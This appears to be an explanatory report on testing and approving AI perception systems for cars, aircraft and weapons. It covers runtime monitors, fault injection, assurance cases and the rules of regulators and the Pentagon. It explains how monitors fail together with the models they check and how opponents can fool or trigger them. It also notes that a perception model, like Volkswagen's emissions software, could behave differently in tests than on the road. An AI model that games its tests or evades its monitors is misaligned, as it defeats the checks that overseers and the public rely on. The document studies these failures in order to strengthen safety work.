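A car can slow down, stop or hand over to a driver. Slowing down is usually the best first step because it reduces the stopping distance whether or not the monitor is right. A car that stops completely in a foggy lane may be hit from behind. Handing over works only if the driver is ready. Tesla says it has repeatedly told drivers to be prepared to intervene at all times (Ott, 2026, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*). NHTSA suspects that in several of the crashes, drivers didn't know that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. A driver who can see the vehicle ahead may assume that the car has detected it too.

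Good performance in ordinary weather can make this worse. In July 2026, AMCI Testing (2026) drove more than 1,000 miles with FSD in fair weather and found it dramatically improved, but the firm's director warned that such progress tends to lull drivers into supervising less closely. The firm had not yet tested it in rain or fog. Tesla's next major version, released to some cars in November 2026, monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles, according to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. If drivers pay less attention as a result, they will take longer to brake at the speeds where a delay is most dangerous.

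Some cars have no driver who can take over. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). If the visibility monitor in such a car raises an alarm, the car has to use whatever its sensors can still detect to slow down and find a safe place to stop.

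When a landing assistant loses the runway in fog, the pilot can use other instruments or abandon the approach and climb away, but can't stop and wait for a better view. An airliner approaching at 70 metres per second on the usual three-degree slope descends about 3.7 metres every second. If the monitor takes three seconds to raise the alarm and the pilot takes two seconds to respond, the aircraft descends about 18 metres before it begins to level off. The approval should therefore set a minimum height for relying on the assistant, and the aircraft must carry enough fuel to try again or reach another airport.

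A weapon can usually decline to engage, as it must when its data link is lost. Declining often means only a missed opportunity, so the weapon's monitor can be set at the strict end of the risk-coverage curve, where the system refuses most doubtful cases. But a system that defends a ship against missiles puts the crew at risk when it declines, and a munition already in flight must be diverted somewhere harmless.

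An opponent can also trigger a fallback on purpose. Someone with a bright lamp might make a driverless taxi stop in a street they chose, and someone with a jammer can protect a target by making a weapon hold fire. An army that misses targets this way will be tempted to relax the threshold for triggering the fallback, so the approval should set that threshold and require a new decision to change it.

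### Shared failure of model and monitor

As with two fused sensors, a second check adds little protection if the same problem defeats both. The probability that a model fails without a usable warning is

P(model fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the model fails).

Suppose the model fails in 2% of encounters and the monitor misses 5% of dangerous conditions overall. If the two failures were independent, both would happen in 0.1% of encounters. But if the monitor misses 60% of the conditions that make the model fail, both happen in 1.2% of encounters, twelve times as often.

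The second case is plausible when the model and the monitor read the same camera. Thick, even dust hides the edges of the vehicle ahead, so the model reports nothing. It also hides the detail that the monitor would use to tell an empty road from a blocked view. The risk is greater if the monitor takes its features from the model's early layers, because any information those layers lose is unavailable to both.

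Tesla's responses describe further crashes in similar conditions where the monitor either gave no sign of trouble or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The monitor and FSD's perception can therefore fail together, but crash records can't show how often, because they rarely include cases where only one of them failed.

After a driver using Tesla's earlier Autopilot system died in 2016, Teslarati reported that NHTSA had asked how the system determines that its sensor input is "compromised or degraded". Tesla said that the cameras had not distinguished the white side of a lorry trailer from a bright sky. A check of image quality might well have found nothing wrong, because the cameras may have been working normally, but the picture contained too little contrast between the trailer and the sky.

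A monitor is much more useful if some of its evidence comes from outside the sensor it is checking. Radar can detect a vehicle that the camera has lost, though it also produces ghost objects. A car can predict much of its sun glare without examining an image, because the time, its compass heading and its position are enough to calculate when the sun will be directly ahead. Local weather reports can give a rough warning of fog.

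NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency thinks bears on the limits of cameras without radar. As Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out, the document's contents are not public, and its title could be literal, ironic or about one narrow technical case, so the title is not evidence that Tesla considers the removal of radar a mistake.

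### Injecting faults

Testers create faults deliberately, a method called fault injection, because waiting for real dust storms would take too long. They set up an obstacle on a closed track or in a simulator, introduce a fault at a recorded moment, and log the model's output along with when the monitor detects the fault, when the alert sounds, when the car begins to slow and when it reaches a safe speed.

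Testers have to introduce the fault before the signal splits between the model and the monitor. Setting a software flag that reads "camera failed" tests the warning and the fallback, but not whether the monitor can recognise a fault. Better faults include a dirty film on the lens, a lamp aimed at the camera, fog of known density, a frozen frame and a half-second delay. Some should develop slowly, because a monitor that compares each frame with the one before may detect a sudden white-out immediately but miss the same loss of contrast spread over two minutes.

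The results belong in a table that shows both components together. These are invented counts for 1,000 runs with a fault and an obstacle.

| | Alert in time | Alert late or absent |
|---|---|---|
| Model finds the obstacle in time | 700 | 180 |
| Model misses it or finds it too late | 60 | 60 |

The model failed in 12% of runs and the monitor in 24%. If these failures were independent, both would have failed in about 29 runs, but both failed in 60. The monitor failed in half the runs where the model failed, so its overall success rate of 76% greatly overstates the protection it gives. The tester should break the 60 runs down by type of fault, because they may all come from one, such as slowly thickening dust. The developer could address that fault with a different sensor or exclude it from the approved conditions.

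The tester also needs runs without faults, on ordinary roads with low sun, white lorries and concrete walls, to count false alarms per hour. The tester has to repeat the tests when the camera software changes, even if the monitor doesn't, because a threshold chosen for one kind of image may be wrong for another. An image with less visible glare could lead the monitor to report no problem when the detector still can't find the car ahead. NHTSA asked Tesla whether photon counting had led it to adjust the thresholds of its visibility checks.

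## Standards, rules and the decision to approve

Suppose a shuttle's detector finds every pedestrian in 3,000 test encounters in fog. A certifier still has to decide whether those encounters resemble the ones the shuttle will have on the road it will use, and whether anything has changed since the tests. An assurance case sets out that reasoning as a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

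### A claim about people in fog

The operator of the campus shuttle wants to add fog to its operational design domain (ODD). Part of the assurance case might read as follows, with invented figures.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | In fog with at least 80 metres' visibility, at up to 20 km/h, the detector fails to find a person in time to stop in fewer than 1 encounter in 1,000 |
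| Context | Campus roads, daylight, model version 12, camera version 3 |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters in fog, with the visibility recorded each time and no late or missed detection |
| Argument | The trials resemble the fog on campus, and a detector worse than the limit would probably have failed at least once |
| Doubt | 2,700 of the encounters took place in a fog chamber with the same two mannequins |

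Safety engineers call a doubt of this kind a defeater. It undermines the step from the test results to the claim, not the results themselves, because a detector that copes well with two particular mannequins could pass 2,700 times and still miss real people. If the certifier sets those runs aside, 300 encounters remain, and the zero-failure rule excludes only failure rates above about 1 in 100. The tests then no longer support the claim, even though nobody saw the detector miss anyone.

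The developer can run more trials with varied people, or weaken the claim and lower the speed limit. It can also answer the doubt directly, for instance by showing that the detector does equally well on 50 new mannequins in the chamber.

The claim covers only "at least 80 metres' visibility", so the shuttle also has to detect when the fog gets thicker than that. If it relies on a weather station on a hill while the fog lies in the valley, it may keep driving in conditions the claim doesn't cover. The case therefore needs another claim, that the runtime monitor recognises visibility below 80 metres early enough for the shuttle to stop, with evidence that does not come only from the detector's own camera.

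An assurance case can also go wrong if its writers already believe the system is safe. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An independent adviser had been involved but had not prevented these failures. A certifier should therefore ask to see which doubts the developer considered and how each was answered, and should have someone outside the project look for more.

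### AMLAS, a method for the trained component

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021. It divides the argument about a trained component into six stages, each with its own evidence. The table applies these stages to the shuttle.

| Stage | What the developer has to show for the fog claim |
|---|---|
| Scope | What the detector does in the shuttle, and which of the shuttle's safety requirements depend on it |
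| Requirements | How "stop for people" becomes a detection distance, a miss rate and a list of fog densities, postures and heights |
| Data | That the images contain enough fog, children and wheelchair users, with correct labels |
| Learning | Why the team chose this network and threshold, and how the model did on the team's own test data |
| Verification | That the model meets the requirements on data the development team has not used |
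| Deployment | That it still meets them in the shuttle, with the real camera, computer, monitor and fallback |

A developer who finds during verification that the detector misses seated people may have to return to the data stage, or to the requirements if they don't cover seated people. The doubt about mannequins is also a verification issue, but the doubt about the weather station concerns deployment, and a team that tests only the network would never discover it.

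AMLAS starts from a safety requirement that someone else has derived from the hazards of the whole vehicle, so the certifier can't use AMLAS to decide whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough. It is also designed more for safety than for security, so a developer who expects decoys has to add a threat model and red-team results to the requirements and verification stages.

### Who judges, and whether the decision binds

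The rules for cars, aircraft and weapons differ most in who examines such an argument.

| | Main requirement | Who judges | Is approval binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, United States | Compliance with federal safety standards | The carmaker, with the regulator checking afterwards | No prior approval exists, but the regulator can order a recall |
| Cars, European Union | Tests, plus an audit of the safety argument for automated driving | A national authority and its testing service | Yes, a carmaker can't sell the type without it |
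| Aircraft, both | Proof that the design meets airworthiness rules by an agreed method | The aviation regulator | Yes |
| Weapons, United States | Testing, legal review and, for some autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials | The defence department | Yes, but a senior official can waive part of it |
| Weapons, United Kingdom | Legal review and management of safety and ethical risks | The defence ministry | Within the ministry |

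### Cars

The older car safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken wire or a software bug. But a detector may miss a person in fog even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards. Developers following it look for "triggering conditions", such as low sun on a wet road, that turn a limit of the design into dangerous behaviour. They redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, and keep searching for unknown ones.

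ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, applies these ideas to AI in road vehicles and adds guidance on data, training and monitoring after release. It is a "publicly available specification", which the International Organization for Standardization can issue before a full standard is ready. UL 4600, first published by the US safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories in 2020, is written for self-driving vehicles. It requires a safety case (an assurance case about safety), an independent assessment of that case, and measurements during use that would show if any claim in the case stopped being true. It lists many topics that the case must address, but sets no maximum miss rate. A company could therefore meet UL 4600 with a poor detector if it argued successfully for a very restricted use. This is reasonable, but it relies on the assessor to notice a weak argument.

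None of these standards is law in itself. Under US law, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal standards and can then sell them. The pedestrian braking standard, FMVSS 127, will add tests with mannequins, but no federal standard requires the carmaker to show anyone a safety case for its perception model. The regulator, NHTSA, can test cars bought from dealers, investigate crashes and order recalls. As the Tesla investigation shows, it may have to ask for basic detection distances years after the cars went on sale.

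In the European Union, a carmaker must get type approval before selling a new model. A national authority, helped by a testing organisation called a technical service, examines the documents and tests sample vehicles. For fully automated driving systems, EU rules from 2022 also require an audit of how the company manages safety and an assessment of its safety argument.

Prior approval also has weaknesses, because the authority depends on the carmaker's documents and the carmaker can choose which country's authority to apply to. Volkswagen's diesel cars had European type approval even though their software recognised the emissions test and ran the engine differently on the road, which US regulators exposed in 2015. A perception model designed around the standard mannequin could also behave differently in the test and on the road, even if its developers were honest.

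### Aircraft

In aviation, the regulator approves a system before it is used, based on a method the regulator has accepted. EASA's concept paper covers AI that assists a pilot (Level 1) and AI that works in a team with one (Level 2). It sets out a chain of objectives for cases where requirements can't be traced to code. The developer defines the operational design domain, justifies the data, trains the model and verifies it, then verifies it again after converting it into software for the aircraft's computer. The second verification matters because a smaller computer may need less precise weights, and that can change which objects the model finds. The paper is non-binding guidance for early applicants.

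EASA developed much of this approach with Daedalean, a Swiss company that makes camera-based aids for pilots. Their joint reports of 2020 and 2021 covered two uses of neural networks in detail, finding a runway and spotting other aircraft. Spotting aircraft demands more of the sensor. If two light aircraft approach each other at a combined 100 metres per second and the pilot needs 15 seconds' warning, the network has to detect the other aircraft at 1,500 metres. At that distance, an aircraft with a 10-metre wingspan is about 25 pixels wide in a 4,000-pixel-wide image covering 60 degrees.

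No network finds an object that small in every frame, so the system combines detections over time before it warns the pilot. The safety requirement applies to the whole encounter, so the developer has to argue from errors per frame to errors per encounter, and here too the frames are not independent trials. The reports found the approach workable but did not approve a product. Using the method to steer an aircraft, rather than to aid a pilot, would require far stronger evidence.

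The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are preparing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. They planned to publish it at the end of 2026. It is meant for models that developers train beforehand and then freeze, so it would not cover a model that keeps learning in flight. Even after it is published, EASA and the FAA will have to accept it as a way of showing compliance. Until they do, each applicant has to agree on a method with the regulator, as Collins did for its altitude network.

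A binding decision also needs an examiner who is free to refuse approval. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. The aircraft's flight-control software acted on readings from a single sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. The software contained no neural network, but a perception model's monitor is supposed to prevent the same error of trusting one sensor without a cross-check.

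### Weapons

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. The 2023 text requires realistic tests to show that a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures. Of the rules compared here, this comes closest to requiring repeated red-team attacks. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Gallego (2026) lists other protections in the directive, including geographical limits on use and a way to terminate an engagement. The text, reproduced in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, also calls for transparent feedback to the operator on system status, which ought to include a warning that a camera is dirty or a radar is jammed. However, the directive does not set a miss rate, a number of trials or a minimum set of decoys.

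Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. The under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of research must all agree to development. For fielding, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. The director of operational testing is represented only in a working group. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in case of "urgent military need". Congress has since required the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the department has disclosed little about the reviews or the weapons involved,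 so outsiders can't judge how strict the reviews are.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The update was due by 3 September, but by early December there was no clear public sign of a new text, so it is uncertain whether the clause on adaptive adversaries will survive. Gallego quotes the memorandum's aim of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires tests of security and reliability, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI*. Congress may also add rules. By July 2026 a Senate panel had approved some on AI and autonomous weapons,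 though its vote alone does not make them law (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026)).

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) gives testers detailed advice on how to meet such requirements. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and that frequent changes to the systems make it even harder to generalise from test results. It recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that a feasible test programme could check, and using mathematical proofs alongside physical tests. Programmes can depart from this guidance.

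The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that Air Force testing of AI relied largely on ad hoc procedures, with no service-wide standards, although most of the projects reviewed followed sound commercial practice. The committee called for a senior official with the authority to impose changes, because the existing chief of AI testing lacked that authority. It also called for instruments on fielded systems to record how their performance changes.

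Since then, the Pentagon has reduced its most independent testing body, the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to report to both the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end contractor support. He called some of its work redundant and expected to save about $300 million a year. The armed services still have their own operational testers, who are separate from the teams that develop the weapons. But those testers answer to the chiefs of the service that wants the weapon, and fewer people outside the services now check their work.

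An October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, suggests that oversight is thin elsewhere too. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the office surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. The division that teaches those principles had filled three of its ten posts. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a memo and are not binding in the way a department instruction would be.

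The UK's equivalent is JSP 936, a defence ministry directive on dependable AI from November 2024. It requires project teams to manage safety, legal and ethical risks throughout a system's life, and requires each major part of the ministry to name a senior officer responsible for this. The rules apply to the ministry's staff, and the ministry itself judges whether they have complied.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The UK is bound by the protocol. The United States has not joined it but carries out legal reviews as a matter of policy. Lawyers reviewing a perception model need error rates from the places where the weapon will operate, because precision on a balanced test set does not predict precision in a city.

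### Geneva and the EU's AI Act

No treaty sets a test that an autonomous weapon must pass. In September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a non-binding text about such weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, then met there in November. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiations on binding rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The conference decides by consensus, so any member can block a stronger result, and campaigners blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome.

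During international talks on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross stressed that these weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet with a known trajectory (WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a military detector to a civilian border service, the exclusion does not cover that use. For cars and aircraft, the Act leaves most requirements to existing vehicle and aviation laws, so type-approval authorities still approve cars and EASA still approves aircraft.

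### Field first or test first

Announcing a new Autonomous Warfare Command, Hegseth argued for speed because "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is due to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. There is a good technical reason to move quickly. If an opponent repaints its trucks every few weeks, a test that takes a year will certify the model against paint that is no longer in use.

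A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 turns this argument into procedure for counter-drone systems. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* lists the main rules. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of getting the information they need. Where tests suggest a low or manageable risk, officials are to give interim or time-limited approval while the paperwork continues. Commanders must weigh the risks of both delay and use, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Hegseth issued a corrected version in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

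Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because soldiers can die while a useful system awaits approval. But the rule on rejections could push officials who have doubts towards approving a system, unless they must explain approvals just as carefully.

In his letter, Gallego argues for testing weapons before fielding them. He warns that hastily fielded weapons could kill US troops, allied forces or civilians, and that an adversary might deliberately deceive one to cause such an incident. A host country might then close its bases to US forces. A decoy could therefore do more damage by causing a weapon to hit the wrong vehicle than by protecting the intended target, and ordinary accuracy tests wouldn't reveal that risk.

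An invented example shows where the two sides differ. Suppose drones kill two soldiers a month at a base, and an independent test of a new interceptor would take three months. Waiting for the test would lead to six deaths that the interceptor could have prevented. Suppose also that, with probability q, the interceptor has a flaw that the test would find but that would otherwise kill 20 people before anyone corrected it. Fielding it at once would cause 20q deaths on average, so it is the better choice only if q is below 0.3. Nobody knows q without testing, and the flaw might kill different people, such as the passengers of a light aircraft rather than soldiers.

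Restricting the early use changes the calculation. If the interceptor works at one base only, in clear weather, with a person confirming each shot, the same flaw might kill two people instead of 20. The expected loss is then at most two lives, and early fielding is the better choice whatever the value of q. This result depends on the restrictions, so an interim approval needs to state them in writing, with an expiry date. The result also depends on the operator being able to recognise a wrong target in the time available.

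Supporters of fast approval often expect to correct a model later with data from use. This works only if someone collects the errors, and three of the ten officials in the watchdog's survey didn't know whether their systems would be monitored. Some errors leave no record, because a truck the model misses drives away, and a drone that destroys a truck may send back no evidence of who was in it. The opponent can also influence the data by showing the system misleading objects, as Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* points out.

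The National Academies committee also warned that the Air Force faced growing risks if it stayed "frozen in place", and recommended testing throughout a system's life, with much more money and staff. Frequent updates need more testing capacity than a single approval does. The Pentagon is asking for faster updates after halving the office that would check them, which is harder to defend than asking for faster updates alone.

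The role of the human may change as well. In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it, and says that future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also reports the department's reply that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If that changed, a model approved as an adviser would need new approval even if its weights stayed the same.

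### What should reopen the decision

An assurance case helps with changes because it shows which claims depend on which evidence. The table lists how four changes would affect the claims about the shuttle or a weapon.

| Change | What it puts in doubt | What to repeat, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Every result measured with the old weights | The recorded encounters, then new ones that the developer hasn't seen |
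| New camera or radar | The match between training data and sensor, and the monitor's thresholds | Trials in fog and fault injection with the new sensor |
| New region | The claim that the trials resemble the place of use | Trials at a local site, with local weather, clothing, vehicles and animals |
| New decoy or pattern | Claims about what an opponent can do | Red-team tests with controls, and recall of real people after any fix |

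A retrained model can miss fewer people overall but still miss some that the old version detected, so a better average is not enough for approval. Suppose the old version misses 20 people in a fixed set of recorded encounters and the new one misses 12, including five that the old version found. The certifier should check whether those five have something in common, since they may all be children or all come from one foggy road.

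European carmakers must have an audited process for software updates and check whether each update affects the type approval. If it does, the authority must approve the change before the update goes out. A US carmaker can send new model weights to its cars without prior approval, provided it still certifies compliance with the federal standards. In aviation, the regulator must approve major changes to a certified design.

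The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests, including when machine learning causes the change. Substantial changes to the algorithms, the environment, the targets or the expected countermeasures can also require a new senior review. The counter-drone memo is looser, forbidding the services to repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change" creates new risk. An engineer can usually judge whether a change to a radio or an explosive is material, but only a test can show whether retraining a network matters. The safest reading is therefore to treat retraining as a material change unless regression tests show that it isn't.

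A certifier can keep this from taking months by approving the update procedure in advance. The developer may retrain the same network for the same sensor and the same use, and the certifier tests each new version on data that the developer never sees. If recall for any group of people falls below its limit, the old version stays in service. The hidden data has to change regularly, as hidden decoys do. This arrangement doesn't suit a weapon that keeps learning in the field, because after the first mission its weights may differ from the ones the certifier approved.

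A new decoy is the easiest trigger for review to overlook because nothing in the system changes. The weights, sensor and region are the same as on the day of approval, so no engineer files a change notice. The approval therefore has to name someone who watches for new decoy patterns and can suspend use before the expiry date.
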